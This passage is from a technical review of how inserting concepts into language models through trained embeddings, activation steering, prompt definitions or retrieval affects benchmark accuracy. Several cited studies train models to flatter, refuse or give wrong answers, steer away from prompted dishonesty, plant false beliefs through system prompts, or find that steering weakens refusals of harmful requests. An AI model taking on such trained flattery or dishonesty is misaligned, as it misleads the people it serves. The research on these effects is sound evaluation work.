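| Generate [token] | 16.5% | 31.2% | 52.3% |
| Do not generate hallucinations | 15.5% | 19.1% | 65.4% |
| Definitions, then the same instruction | 17.5% | 21.6% | 60.9% |

Telling the model to avoid the token's concept lowered the share of correct answers by 7.5 points, a relative loss of 30%. The loss was about the same with the definitions in the prompt and slightly larger with the ordinary word, so the learned embedding probably didn't cause it. The model declined to answer more often, but it was no better at declining the questions it would have got wrong.

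The effect of the opposite instruction, to produce hallucinations, is harder to interpret. Sastre and Rosá take the rise in hallucinations as a sign that the token carries the concept. But that rise was 2.5 points, which could be chance, while the share of unanswered questions rose by 6.1 points. An instruction to hallucinate should not make a model more cautious. Correct answers fell under both instructions, so part of the loss may come from having any strange token in the system prompt. A sham insertion could have tested this, for example by using the same instructions with an untrained token.

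### Two new words at once

The effects of new words weaken when a prompt contains two of them. In Park and colleagues' experiment, adding "~kidmode" to "~short" lengthened the average answer from 53 to 82 words. Adding "~short" to "~kidmode" had a larger effect, lowering the child-friendliness score from 6.1 to 4.1, not far above the original model's 3.0. Park and colleagues had trained the two embeddings separately, so neither had appeared in a prompt with the other.

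The concepts themselves may also conflict, since a very short answer leaves little room for a patient explanation. Asking the model for both properties in plain English would show how much of the drop comes from this conflict, but Park and colleagues don't report this test.

Hewitt and colleagues found that the training prompts affect how well new words combine. When they trained each word with a single form of request, prompts that combined two words closed 52% of the gap on average. Training with several forms, some of which asked for the opposite of the concept, raised this to 76%. Adding a penalty on long embeddings lowered it to 54%, although the same penalty slightly improved the results for single words.

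They also trained three words together: one for short answers, one for answers with many numbers, and one for answers to which a stronger model assigns high probability. With the first word alone, 74% of answers were short. With a prompt for short answers with many numbers, only 40% were short. They deliberately chose properties that conflict, as shorter answers usually contain fewer numbers.

*Compositional Steering of Large Language Models with Steering Tokens* (2026) trains a separate token that means "and" and keeps the embeddings for the individual behaviours frozen. The combined tokens steered the model better than written instructions did, with answers of comparable quality, and the "and" token also worked for combinations that were absent from its training. This suggests that training can repair much of the weakening. But all these experiments mainly measure whether both concepts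 appear in the answer. To find out whether two new words also make a model worse at arithmetic, researchers would have to give it problems with known answers while both words are in the prompt.

### A benchmark with the new word in the prompt

Hewitt and colleagues, Park and colleagues, and Sastre and Rosá did not run a standard test of mathematics, coding or broad academic knowledge with the new word in every prompt. HotpotQA is a standard benchmark, but a token about hallucinations is supposed to change how a model answers factual questions, so its HotpotQA results can't show what an unrelated word would do. Running a benchmark without the word in the prompts would not measure the word's effect either, because a correctly blocked token can't change the result.

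Such a test would need four versions of each question: one with no new word, one with the trained word, one with the same word before training, and one with an English phrase that has the same meaning. If accuracy also falls with the untrained word, an unfamiliar token is enough to cause a loss. If it falls with the English phrase, the request itself causes a loss. Asking for an answer under 50 words, for example, leaves little room to work through a mathematics problem. Any further loss with the trained word would come from the learned embedding.

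The test could be simpler for a noun. A researcher could replace "footbridge" with "drosket" in arithmetic problems about people crossing a footbridge, leaving out any problem where the tide would matter. The correct answers would stay the same, so counting the problems the model newly gets wrong and those it newly gets right would directly measure how much accuracy it loses by using the new word.

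## Adding a concept vector while the model runs

Activation steering adds a vector for a concept to the model's activations without changing the weights. The vector is added whatever the topic, so a model steered towards tidal footbridges also has the footbridge vector added when it does arithmetic. Benchmark scores usually change little at low strength, but at high strength the model stops producing usable text. The strength at which damage begins varies so much between models and set-ups that a single score at a single strength is weak evidence that steering is harmless.

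### Strength, layer and position

Written as a formula, the usual vector is:

v = average activation with the concept − average activation without it

The operator then replaces the activation h of a token at some layer with:

h′ = h + αv

Here α is the strength. A negative α pushes the model away from the concept.

Researchers often scale v to a length of 1, so that α is the length of the added vector. A push of a given length can still be large in one model and tiny in another, because the typical length of an activation varies by orders of magnitude. Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, therefore measure strength as a ratio:

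ρ = α / typical length of an activation at that layer

At ρ = 0.2, the added vector is a fifth as long as a typical activation. If the vector is at right angles to the activation, adding it turns the activation by about 11 degrees at ρ = 0.2 and about 22 degrees at ρ = 0.4.

The layer matters because activation vectors are longer in later layers, so the same α changes them proportionally less. A change in an early layer also passes through more later layers. The choice of tokens matters because the model uses the activations of earlier tokens when it processes later ones, so steering every token of a long prompt disturbs far more of the computation than steering only the last token.

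Even a well-aimed vector makes a model worse at predicting some texts, because making some texts more probable must make others less so. Hao, Panda and colleagues (2025), in *Patterns and Mechanisms of Contrastive Activation Engineering*, steered a small Gemma model with a vector for French. In a random sample of texts, a French text gained the most probability and a Dutch text lost the most. An English benchmark would not have detected the loss in Dutch.

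### What happens as the strength increases

*Interpretable Steering of Large Language Models with Feature Guided Activation Additions* (Soo, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared four kinds of steering vector in Gemma-2-2B, adding each to every token at layer 12. One was the difference between average activations on texts with and without the concept. The other three used a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that splits activations into thousands of components called features, which are often easier to interpret. The paper's own method finds the features that differ most between texts with and without the concept, drops those that are active in many kinds of text, and computes a vector that should change the remaining features.

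For all four, perplexity on web text began to rise sharply at a strength of about 40. Scores on MMLU and MMLU-Pro stayed close to the original below about 50, fell steeply between 50 and 150, and approached zero beyond that. Scores near zero are far below chance, so the most strongly steered models had evidently stopped giving usable answers.

Weak steering may still reduce general ability where the curve is flat, because the test was too small to detect minor losses reliably. Soo and colleagues used 285 questions, the first five from each of MMLU's 57 subjects. If steering with one vector flipped 10% of the answers, a test of that size would have an 80% chance of detecting a loss of about 5 points and could easily miss a smaller one. Three of the methods slightly raised the MMLU-Pro score at low strength. Soo and colleagues suggest that a little noise may help the model, but with only ten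 questions per category, chance is a simpler explanation.

Scoring may also affect the shape of the curve. A multiple-choice score changes only when another option overtakes the model's first choice, so a small push can make the right answer less probable without affecting the score. Dutta and colleagues found that right answers often have a wide lead, so their probability can fall a long way before the score changes. Measures of steering success often have no such threshold. Yu and colleagues, for example, scored a questionnaire about moral values by averaging the possible ratings, weighted by their probability. This score rose almost in proportion to steering strength in 68 of 70 combinations of model and moral concept. Steering can therefore seem to work before it reduces general ability, partly because the measure of success picks up small changes that accuracy misses. Reporting the probability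 of the right answer as well as the accuracy would reveal a loss earlier.

Yu and colleagues studied vectors for five moral concepts, such as care, loyalty and sanctity. They gave 11 models the same 2,000 MMLU questions at strengths up to ρ = 0.4 in both directions, twice the range of their main experiments. The table shows the change in points for three models, each in its base and instruction-tuned version:

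| Model | Layer | Unsteered | ρ = −0.4 | −0.2 | +0.2 | +0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, base | 14 | 60.25% | −0.65 | −0.15 | +0.15 | −0.15 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, tuned | 14 | 62.90% | −2.85 | −0.60 | −0.30 | −0.70 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, base | 18 | 68.90% | −5.20 | −2.15 | +0.05 | −1.30 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, tuned | 3 | 70.40% | +0.25 | +0.20 | +0.05 | +0.10 |
| Mistral-7B, base | 31 | 56.40% | −4.65 | −1.85 | −2.25 | −4.35 |
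| Mistral-7B, tuned | 11 | 57.65% | −0.90 | −0.15 | +0.30 | +0.30 |

Up to ρ = 0.2, none of the 11 models lost more than 2.25 points. At 0.4, two base models lost about 5 points, a clear decline but not a collapse. Testing at only one strength can miss a loss: the Qwen base model showed none at +0.2 but lost 2 points at −0.2.

Yu and colleagues conclude that instruction tuning makes models more robust to steering, but the apparent benefit could come from the choice of layer. They steered each model at the layer where the moral vectors worked best, and in three of the four pairs that layer differed between the tuned and untuned versions. In the fourth pair, Llama-3.1-8B, they steered both versions at the same layer, and the tuned version lost more general ability.

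This is also a mild test. The researchers steered only the last token of the prompt, so the model processed the rest of the question without the vector. They then took the most probable of the four answer letters as the model's answer, so even a model that could no longer answer questions would have scored about 25% by chance. A model that writes a long answer with the vector added at every step could lose much more ability.

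The choice of vector matters as well as the steering strength. When Yu and colleagues built the vectors from sparse-autoencoder features, the tuned Llama-3.1-8B lost about 3.4 points at ρ = 0.2 in either direction, compared with at most 0.6 for the plain vectors. The feature vectors tended to shift the moral ratings more, so a lower strength might have been enough. The comparison is also less reliable because the unsteered model scored 65.2% in this experiment and 62.9% in the other, although both were supposed to use the same questions. That unexplained 2.3-point difference is larger than most of the losses in the table.

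### Vectors made from few examples

The number of examples behind a vector also affects the damage. Hao and colleagues built vectors for traits such as honesty and openness from between 1 and 89 pairs of contrasting examples, then steered two Llama 3 models at a strength of 2. These are the average relative changes in MMLU score:

| Pairs of examples | Llama 3 8B | Llama 3 70B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −30.7% | −60.0% |
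| 3 | −4.8% | −17.3% |
| 13 | +3.6% | −9.3% |
| 89 | +3.7% | −8.4% |

Hao and colleagues explain that a larger sample averages out features that have nothing to do with the trait. This is plausible, but the vectors probably differed in length too. They multiplied the raw difference between averages by 2 without first scaling it to a fixed length. If the true difference has length S and the random variation in a single pair has length N, the expected squared length of the average over n pairs is:

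length² = S² + N²/n

If S = 1 and N = 3, for illustration, a vector from one pair would be about 3.2 long and a vector from 89 pairs about 1.05. At the same nominal strength, the one-pair vector would push the model about three times as far. Repeating the test with vectors of equal length would show how much of the damage comes from the irrelevant features rather than the extra length.

On MMLU, the 70B model lost more than the 8B model at every sample size. This also conflicts with one of the paper's main conclusions, that larger models resist damage from steering better, which was based on ratings of how coherent the steered text was. A strength of 2 may be a larger relative change in the 70B model, so neither result settles whether larger models are more resistant.

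They also recorded the probability that the steered 8B model assigned to the unsteered model's answers. Perplexity rose on almost all topics, even at a strength of 1. This rise is harder to interpret as damage, because nearly any change to a model makes its earlier answers less probable, whether or not the new answers are worse. Like KL divergence, this perplexity measures how much the model has changed.

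Steering can also harm a model's output without inserting the concept. On test questions similar to those used to create the vectors, steering worked at strengths up to about 2 in the 8B model and 6 in the 70B model. On more realistic questions, it had no obvious effect on the trait, but the text still became less coherent as the strength increased.

### Steering only the tokens that need it

Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues (2026), in *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*, tested whether steering only some tokens reduces the damage. They gave Llama 3.3 70B a system prompt that told it to hide its mistakes or dismiss people's feelings, then steered it back towards honesty or compassion.

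Let u be the steering vector scaled to length 1, and p the projection of a token's activation on u, which measures how far the activation extends in that direction. A simple classifier supplies a boundary m between honest and dishonest answers. The three methods are:

| Method | Which tokens change | What is added |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform | All | αv |
| Target | Those with p < m | (s − p)u |
| Mirror | Those with p < m | 2α(m − p)u |

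The target s is the average projection of honest answers plus α standard deviations. The target method moves every token below the boundary to s, while the mirror method moves a token further the more dishonest it looks.

Herbster and colleagues measured general ability with MMLU and two tests of open-ended answers, using the steering strengths that best restored honesty or compassion while keeping the text coherent. Uniform steering lowered all three scores at these strengths and severely damaged them at higher ones. The mirror method preserved ability best. The target method did nearly as well when steering towards compassion, but it reduced Llama's ability when steering towards honesty.

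They attribute this loss to where the classifier places ordinary text. The classifier learned to separate honest answers from dishonest ones, and a chemistry question is neither. In Llama, many tokens in the benchmark prompts fell below or close to the honesty boundary, so the target method treated them as dishonest.

An example with invented positions shows why this hurts the target method more. Suppose the boundary is at 0 and honest answers average 1, with a standard deviation of 0.1. The researchers used α = 36 for the target method, which puts the target at 4.6, and α = 4 for the mirror method. The target method then moves a neutral token at −0.1 by 4.7, almost as far as the 5.6 it moves a clearly dishonest token at −1. The mirror method moves the neutral token by only 0.8 and the dishonest one by 8.

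The mirror method's advantage is partly a matter of weaker steering, though. The table gives the average ratings from a judge model, on a scale of 0 to 100, for steering towards honesty:

| Method | Honesty, all tokens | Coherence, all tokens | Honesty, response only | Coherence, response only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 75 | 89 | 38 | 91 |
| Target | 77 | 87 | 42 | 89 |
| Mirror | 62 | 89 | 42 | 91 |

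Without steering, the model scored 24 for honesty under the dishonest prompt and 93 under an honest one. The mirror method restored the least honesty, with a score of 62. A matched comparison would weaken the other two methods until they also scored 62, then measure the losses in general ability. The compassion results are closer to a matched comparison, so they are better evidence that leaving some tokens unsteered helps. The target method scored 75 for compassion and uniform steering scored 78, but only uniform steering clearly harmed general ability.

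The table also shows that coherence rose by about 2 points when the researchers steered only the tokens the model wrote and not the prompt, but uniform steering then raised honesty by only 14 points instead of 51. Steering fewer tokens therefore won't necessarily do less damage for the same effect, because the operator may have to increase the strength to get that effect.

Coherence ratings are a poor substitute for ability tests. Herbster and colleagues only considered settings that kept at least 90% of the original coherence, but uniform steering still lowered the benchmark scores. It also caused changes that multiple-choice tests would miss. At high strength, uniform steering towards compassion lengthened replies from about 360 tokens to about 1,000, and in long conversations it made the model repeat itself more than the other methods did.

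### A baseline that could not fall

Li, Fastowski and colleagues (2026), in *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors*, report that steering left general ability virtually unchanged, with maximum changes in accuracy "typically below 5%". They tested six models on MMLU and the TriviaQA quiz questions, steering each with three vectors in both directions.

| Model | MMLU, unsteered | MMLU, steered | TriviaQA, unsteered | TriviaQA, steered |
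|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3B | 66.6% | 66.5–67.1% | 37.5% | 37.5% |
| Gemma 7B | 22.0% | 22.0% | 33.7% | 32.6–33.6% |
| Llama 7B | 59.6% | 51.1–56.0% | 47.0% | 43.3–46.3% |
| Qwen 7B | 46.1% | 42.9–58.4% | 18.0% | 18.0% |
| Qwen 14B | 78.2% | 75.0–78.4% | 62.8% | 62.8% |
| Qwen 32B | 82.7% | 81.1–81.4% | 64.2% | 64.2% |

Gemma scored 22.0% on MMLU without steering and in every steered run. This is below the 25% expected from guessing, so there was no measured ability to lose. The score would stay constant if the model always gave the same letter, or if the scoring program misread its answers the same way each time. Either way, the unchanged score is not evidence that steering is harmless.

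The TriviaQA scores of all four Qwen models are also identical to the decimal in every run. The same vectors changed Qwen 7B's MMLU score by up to 12 points, so they should have changed at least a few TriviaQA answers. Most likely, the vectors were not active during this test.

Another problem is that Qwen 7B scored 46.1% on MMLU without steering, 20 points below the smaller Qwen 3B, while Yu and colleagues measured 70.4% for Qwen 7B. The scoring probably missed many of the model's answers here because of their form. Steering raised the score to as much as 58.4%, perhaps by changing how the model phrased its answers rather than what it knew.

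Li and colleagues list twelve maximum changes, ten of which are below 5 points. Without Gemma's MMLU score and the four frozen TriviaQA scores, five of the remaining seven are below 5 points. The clearest harm was to Llama 7B, whose MMLU score fell in all six runs, by 6 points on average and by 8.5 at worst, which is a quarter of its accuracy above chance.

Yu and colleagues' study contains a similar case. The tuned version of Qwen3-30B scored 26.45% on MMLU before steering, and steering changed that score by less than a point at every strength. The base version scored 76.25% in another of their experiments, so the low score probably reflects a problem with the answer format, and its stability is not evidence that the model is robust to steering.

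Steering can also weaken a model's refusals of harmful requests. Li and colleagues report that one can reduce this separate problem by removing the part of the vector that overlaps with the model's internal direction for refusing.

### Predicting side effects on other behaviours

*Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (Ong, Sim and colleagues, 2026) measured how steering one behaviour changes others. The researchers made vectors for 67 behaviours, such as taking initiative, giving examples and admitting uncertainty, in each of three models (Gemma-3-4B, Gemma-3-12B and Qwen2.5-7B). In each model, 47 to 52 of the vectors reliably changed the intended behaviour.

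For each vector, the researchers first found the range of strengths that left the text fluent, meaning that perplexity rose by at most 20% and the text did not become too repetitive. On a scale adjusted for the layer, the limits were between 0.008 and 0.06 in Gemma-3-4B and between 0.3 and 0.8 in Qwen2.5-7B, so a strength that is safe in one model can be far too high for another.

The steered models then answered each of 96 prompts four times at each of five strengths. A judge model rated every answer on all 67 behaviours, mostly from 1 to 4. The effect of steering behaviour i on behaviour j is the slope of j's rating as the strength of i increases, averaged over the prompts. Ong and colleagues arrange these slopes in a grid, which they call a cross-effect matrix.

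Between 33% and 50% of the pairs showed a statistically significant effect, which amounts to roughly 22 to 33 side effects for each steered behaviour. The median significant effect was 0.20 to 0.25 points over the full range of strengths. Random vectors changed the ratings by about 0.007 points even at 7.5 times the usual strength, but this control covered only six cases.

About 64% of the variation in the matrix follows a single pattern, in which replies become more elaborate or more terse. Much of what steering does to other behaviours is therefore a general change in style, like the one *CapTrack* found after fine-tuning. This isn't a loss of ability in itself, but a model that explains less may also make more mistakes on problems that take several steps.

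A common shortcut for predicting side effects is to compare the vectors. Their cosine similarity is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles:

cos(vᵢ, vⱼ) = vᵢ · vⱼ / (‖vᵢ‖ ‖vⱼ‖)

Similarity explained at most 19% of the variation in side effects for behaviours left out of the fit, and the best variant explained 23%. The researchers chose that variant after seeing the results, so 23% may be too high. One problem is that similarity is the same in both directions, but side effects can differ. In Gemma-3-4B, steering towards thoroughness made the model admit uncertainty more often, but steering towards admitting uncertainty made it less thorough. Among pairs with significant effects both ways, 18 to 26% had opposite signs. Most pairs agreed in sign, so this asymmetry can explain only part of why similarity predicts poorly.

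Ong and colleagues' own forecast accounts for what the model does to the vector after the operator adds it:

predicted effect of i on j = (Wvᵢ) · rⱼ

The matrix W estimates how a change at the steered layer appears a few layers later, and the probe rⱼ estimates from the activations there how strongly a reply shows behaviour j. Both come from ordinary text without any steering. For the 10% of effects it predicted to be largest, the method got the direction right in 68 to 78% of cases, compared with 50 to 58% for always guessing the more common direction. It predicted size less well. Its rankings of side effects had a correlation of 0.27 to 0.39 with the measured ones, and a baseline using only which behaviours tend to change under any steering was better at identifying the largest effects.

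The forecast is therefore useful for choosing which behaviours to check first, but it can't replace the checks. It also depends on the judge's ratings. When one of the researchers rated 15 of the behaviours without seeing the judge's scores, the two agreed well on only four. Most importantly for general ability, the judge rated how strongly each reply showed a behaviour, not whether the answer was correct. To predict a loss in mathematics this way, researchers would need a probe that recognises correct solutions and would have to test its forecasts against the model's results on problems with the vector switched on.

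## Putting the concept in the prompt or retrieving it

Adding a concept as text leaves a model's weights unchanged, so researchers often record the loss in general ability as zero. This is correct for requests sent without the text, but when the text is present, it can change the model's answers to unrelated questions. In recent large models, these changes mostly cancel out in the average score, but not always.

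### Three ways to supply the text

The simplest way to give a model a new concept is to put a definition in the system prompt, such as "A drosket is a footbridge that people can cross only at low tide". The model then receives the definition with every request.

Worked examples show the concept in use. Hewitt and colleagues told a model that it would learn the word "~foo" and gave it ten questions containing the word, each with an acceptable and an unacceptable answer. They then told the model to keep using the word in the same way.

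Retrieval keeps the text outside the model and adds it to the prompt when a question seems to need it. In *RAGStress* (2026), a benchmark for retrieval systems, the system compares a vector for the question with vectors for the stored passages and puts the five closest passages before the question. This kind of search returns the closest passages even when none is relevant, unless the system also requires a minimum similarity.

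### How well the model picks up the concept

Hewitt and colleagues tested the ten-example prompt on Gemma-3-4B, the small model for which they also trained embeddings, and on two larger models, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The table shows how much of the gap between ordinary answers and the training answers each method closed:

| Concept | Gemma, examples | Flash, examples | Pro, examples | Gemma, trained embedding |
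|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single-sentence answers | 71% | 82% | 90% | 98% |
| Frequent use of "like" | 13% | 140% | 83% | 103% |
| Flattery | 30% | 109% | 107% | 103% |
| Refusal | 67% | 110% | 109% | 95% |
| Wrong answers | 49% | 41% | 40% | 103% |
| Average | 46% | 96% | 86% | 101% |

Ten examples taught Gemma less than half of what the embedding did, but they worked well in the Gemini models for every concept except wrong answers. Flash scored higher than Pro mostly because it overused "like". With scores capped at 100%, Flash would average 85% and Pro 83%.

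For each of 24 false claims, Slocum and colleagues had Claude 4.5 Sonnet write 20 system prompts and kept the one that most increased Llama 3.3 70B's belief in the claim. With these prompts, Llama used the claims in related tasks, such as writing code for a smart oven. But it often gave up a claim when the researchers told it to reason from first principles, asked it to find the error in a text that supported the claim, or had another model argue against the claim for four turns.

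The likely reason is that the prompted model still has the original fact in its weights, and a challenge makes it more apt to use that fact. The weights hold no competing meaning for an invented word, so this weakness probably matters less for "drosket" than for a false baking temperature.

### Why researchers enter the cost as zero

*MedKIT* (2026) compares ways of updating a model's medical knowledge. Its table of lost abilities gives in-context editing and retrieval a score of zero "by construction", because they leave the weights unchanged. *Moir* (2026), a paper on knowledge editing, also calls methods that keep the original parameters "safe by construction", though slower to run.

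Putting a concept in the prompt leaves the model's weights unchanged, so removing the text restores the original answers. While the text is there, though, it can change answers it shouldn't affect. In GPT-J experiments by Yao and colleagues, for example, IKE changed answers about neighbouring facts.

Retrieval can avoid this if it adds nothing to unrelated questions. *Revisiting Parameter-Based Knowledge Editing in Large Language Models* (2026) tests a retrieval method called SCR on a reasoning model based on Llama. After a long series of updates, the model gave the new answer to 90% of the edited questions, and its locality score stayed at 15.5%. The unchanged score is consistent with SCR leaving unrelated questions alone, but it is weak evidence that the method is harmless, because a score that starts at 15.5% has little room to fall.

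### Three versions of each question

A proper test runs the same unrelated benchmark three times: with nothing added, with neutral text of equal length, and with the definition. The differences separate two possible causes of a loss:

effect of extra text = accuracy with neutral text − accuracy with nothing

effect of the concept = accuracy with the definition − accuracy with neutral text

The two effects add up to the total change. Each comparison should also count flips.

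In an experiment on long conversations, *What if LLMs Ate Their Words* (2026) matches length by word count, replacing a model's earlier replies with a neutral phrase repeated until it has as many words as the original. Matching tokens would be more exact, because the model processes tokens and an invented word such as "drosket" may take several.

The neutral text also needs the same introduction as the definition. *When Irrelevant Text Matters* (2026) reports that, in models that answer questions about images, irrelevant text usually changed more answers when the prompt presented it as possibly related to the image. Telling the model to study a definition carefully could have a similar effect. If the neutral text came without that instruction, the instruction's effect would look like an effect of the concept.

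Content can matter far more than length. *Do Images Speak Louder than Words?* (2026) also tests models on image questions, using ones they had already answered correctly. Accuracy stayed close to 100% after neutral paragraphs but fell much further after a misleading paragraph of the same length. This result shows why filler text can't replace the definition when measuring losses, although a correct definition should do less harm than an argument for a wrong answer.

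### Stable averages and unstable answers

Early work on irrelevant text used arithmetic problems. *Wrong and More Confident* (2026) recounts that Shi and colleagues found in 2023 that one irrelevant sentence sharply lowered accuracy on school problems, and that Mirzadeh and colleagues reported losses of up to 65% from a single clause in 2024. The irrelevant text was inside the problem itself, so a model could easily mistake it for information it was supposed to use.

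In *The Illusion of Robustness*, Zhang, Koyejo and Yang (2026) made ten texts of 10,000 tokens each from meaningless strings of letters and put them in a separate message before the question. They tested eight models on up to 500 questions from each of four benchmarks, with reasoning turned off or at its lowest setting. For each question, they collected 20 answers without the added text and 20 with it.

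Let Δᵢ be the change in the share of correct answers to question i, averaged over the ten texts. The mean of Δᵢ gives the usual change in accuracy. Zhang and colleagues also report the average size of the change, regardless of direction:

instability = average of |Δᵢ|

If one question goes from 90% correct to 70% and another from 30% to 50%, the mean change is zero but the instability is 20 points. Chance alone produces some instability. A question that the model answers correctly half the time would typically differ by about 13 points between two sets of 20 answers. Zhang and colleagues estimated this noise floor by resampling the answers given without added text, then subtracted it. These are the results on MMLU-Pro:

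| Model | Accuracy without text | Mean change (points) | Instability (points) | Average drop in the worst tenth (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 80.2% | +0.3 | 2.4 | 10.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 81.2% | −2.1 | 4.6 | 26.2 |
| GPT-4.1 | 78.0% | 0.0 | 4.3 | 19.7 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 79.0% | +0.2 | 4.8 | 15.9 |
| Grok 4.20 | 67.9% | +0.1 | 5.4 | 21.4 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 74.9% | −3.6 | 8.3 | 47.3 |
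| gpt-oss-120b | 77.4% | −0.6 | 3.6 | 15.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 81.7% | +2.3 | 5.9 | 17.6 |

Mean accuracy on this benchmark barely changed for most models, so treating the loss as zero would be nearly right for that measure. It would be wrong for Mistral, and for DeepSeek on the factual questions of SimpleQA, where accuracy fell by 5.9 points. Gemini's accuracy rose by 8.5 points on graduate-level science questions.

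The instability scores may understate the effect of any one text. Zhang and colleagues averaged over ten texts before measuring the size of the change, so a question that one text made easier and another made harder could show no change. A definition in a system prompt is a single fixed text, so its effects don't average out this way.

It would be hard to predict which questions a model will answer differently. The changes in one model did not correlate with those in another on MMLU-Pro. A model's uncertainty about a question weakly predicted how much its answers would change, but not whether they would get better or worse. When GPT-5.4 got worse at an MMLU-Pro question, the most common reason was a new calculation error.

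A definition is much shorter than 10,000 tokens, but even ten tokens of meaningless text changed some answers. Longer text generally had a larger effect, although for GPT-5.5 the drop in the worst tenth stopped growing after 100 tokens. In GPT-5.4, a history of other questions and answers from the same benchmark made answers less stable than meaningless strings or random web pages did. If this holds for other models, worked examples may disturb unrelated answers more than a plain definition does.

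Letting GPT-4.1 reason step by step through each MMLU-Pro question reduced its instability from 4.3 to 1.3 points. But training a model to follow instructions seems to make the problem worse. On the original MMLU, the added text lowered the score of the base version of Qwen3.5-9B by 1.0 point and that of the instruction-tuned version by 4.5 points.

### When length alone lowers accuracy

In *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, Du, Tian and colleagues (2025) tested whether long prompts cause errors even when a model can find everything it needs. They split each problem into its facts and its question, then put filler between them. In a separate run, they checked whether the model could recite the facts and the question word for word.

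With 30,000 tokens of essays as filler, Llama-3.1-8B could still recite 970 of 1,000 MMLU problems exactly, but its accuracy on MMLU fell by 24.2 points. Its accuracy on a simpler task, adding three of 50 listed numbers, fell from 96% to below 40% with only 7,000 tokens of filler.

Essays might distract the model, so Du and colleagues also ran tests with blank spaces instead, and then with tokens hidden from the model. With 30,000 hidden tokens, Llama still lost 21.1 points on MMLU and 19.6 on the mathematics problems in GSM8K. The hidden tokens left a gap in the position numbers the model uses to track how far apart words are, so this test can't separate the effect of length from the effect of distance between the facts and the question.

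Du and colleagues also tested a setup that more closely resembles putting a definition in a system prompt. They put the blank spaces before the whole problem, which kept the facts next to the question. With 30,000 spaces, accuracy fell by up to 20 points in Llama and 17 in Mistral-7B.

The larger commercial models in the study lost less. With 30,000 spaces between the facts and the question, GPT-4o lost 1.0 point on MMLU and 7.0 on GSM8K, while Gemini 2.0 gained 6.2 on GSM8K. Claude's MMLU score apparently fell by 67.6 points, to 14.6%. That is well below chance, so the model had probably stopped giving answers in the expected form. The Claude results also contain identical rows for two different tasks, most likely a copying error, so they are poor evidence for or against a loss in ability.

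Other experiments found almost no loss from long irrelevant text. In *Context Discipline and Performance Correlation* (2026), Llama-3.1-70B scored 98.5% on 200 questions without added text and 98% with 15,000 words of it. The difference is one question, and the test was too easy to reveal a moderate loss. *Evaluating the Sensitivity of LLMs to Prior Context* (2025) put shuffled passages from books before science questions and found that accuracy barely changed for most models. The task instructions came after the passages, immediately before the question, which may have helped the models ignore them.

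These results suggest that the damage depends on the model and the prompt's layout as well as its length. A single definition is far shorter than any of the texts that caused large losses. But an operator who keeps adding concepts to a system prompt could reach 10,000 tokens with 200 definitions of 50 tokens each.

Du and colleagues reduced the loss by having the model first copy out the relevant facts, then solve the problem in a new prompt that contained only those facts. With 26,250 tokens of essay filler, this raised Mistral's GSM8K score from 35.5% to 66.7%. The same procedure could remove definitions that a question doesn't need, if the model can identify them.

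### Retrieved passages on questions that needed none

Retrieval keeps the prompt shorter, but it can add the wrong text. *In RAG We Trust?* (2026) tests a model on questions about well-known people and things, and the model could answer many of them from memory. It was about six points more accurate without passages than with the ones the system normally retrieved. Asked which team Kaepernick played for, it answered "San Francisco 49ers" without passages and "Not enough information" with them.

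When the researchers supplied three true passages on other topics, the model declined to answer in all 147 runs. They attribute this to a set-up that bound the model to the supplied evidence, so the result reflects that constraint as much as the irrelevant text. *RAGStress* avoids this problem with a neutral prompt that does not tell the model to distrust the passages or report inconsistencies. It also uses the same 700 MMLU questions with and without retrieval, the right comparison for measuring how much a retrieval system harms performance on questions the model could already answer.

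A system could also skip retrieval when the model is confident. *R³AG* (2026) recommends this after describing a quiz question that the model could answer from memory but where retrieval was harmful. But a model can be confident and wrong, especially about a fact that has changed since its training.

### The share of requests that carry the text

The total cost depends on how often unrelated requests carry the added text:

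average cost = share of unrelated requests with the text × loss when it is present

Suppose adding a concept's definition to the prompt lowers a model's accuracy on unrelated questions from 80% to 78%. If the definition is in the system prompt, it accompanies every request, so average accuracy on unrelated questions falls by 2 percentage points. If a retrieval system adds it to 3% of unrelated requests, the average drop is 0.06 points.

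A rare error can still matter if each occurrence loses enough points. If the model declines to answer whenever it receives an irrelevant passage, each such request loses the full 80 points. If this happens in 3% of requests, the average loss is 2.4 points, more than the loss from including the definition in every prompt.

The same calculation allows a comparison with fine-tuning. Suppose fine-tuning inserts the concept equally well and lowers accuracy by 0.5 points across all unrelated questions. If a definition lowers accuracy by 2 points when it is in the prompt, it does less harm on average only if fewer than 25% of unrelated requests include it.

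Conversations raise that share, because retrieved text often stays in the history. If a passage about droskets is retrieved in the third of ten turns and the other nine turns are unrelated, the passage is present for seven of those nine. Deleting it after the third turn would bring the share back to zero, although the model's answer about droskets would remain in the history.

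## Twelve methods on the same updates: the MedKIT comparison

Most insertion studies test one or two kinds of method on their own choice of facts and models, so their losses are hard to compare. Lukas Thede, who led *CapTrack*, published *MedKIT* with other colleagues in September 2026. *MedKIT* uses twelve methods to insert the same facts and measures what each one damages. The two direct weight edits did by far the most harm. Fine-tuning with replay inserted the facts best overall and caused a small loss. The losses of the milder methods are too close together and too noisy to rank.

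### The updates and the questions

The facts come from HemOnc.org, a database of cancer-treatment comparisons based on published trials. Each fact compares two treatments for a particular cancer, clinical setting and outcome measure. For example, the drug combination FULV is inferior to IFL for disease-free survival when doctors use it as an additional treatment for colon cancer. The benchmark has 6,196 such comparisons. The experiments inserted 283 from 2025 onwards, which the models probably hadn't seen in training, by date in 48 weekly batches.

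The same comparison gives rise to several questions:

| Question | What the model has to do |
|---|---|
| Original | Choose "superior", "inferior" or "no difference" for FULV compared with IFL |
| Reworded | Make the same choice when the question has different wording |
| Reversed | Compare IFL with FULV, so that the right answer becomes "superior" |
| Open comparison | Describe in its own words how the two treatments compare |
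| Open recommendation | Recommend a treatment, although the question names neither combination |
| Locality probe | Compare two treatments for another condition, usually in the same group of cancers |

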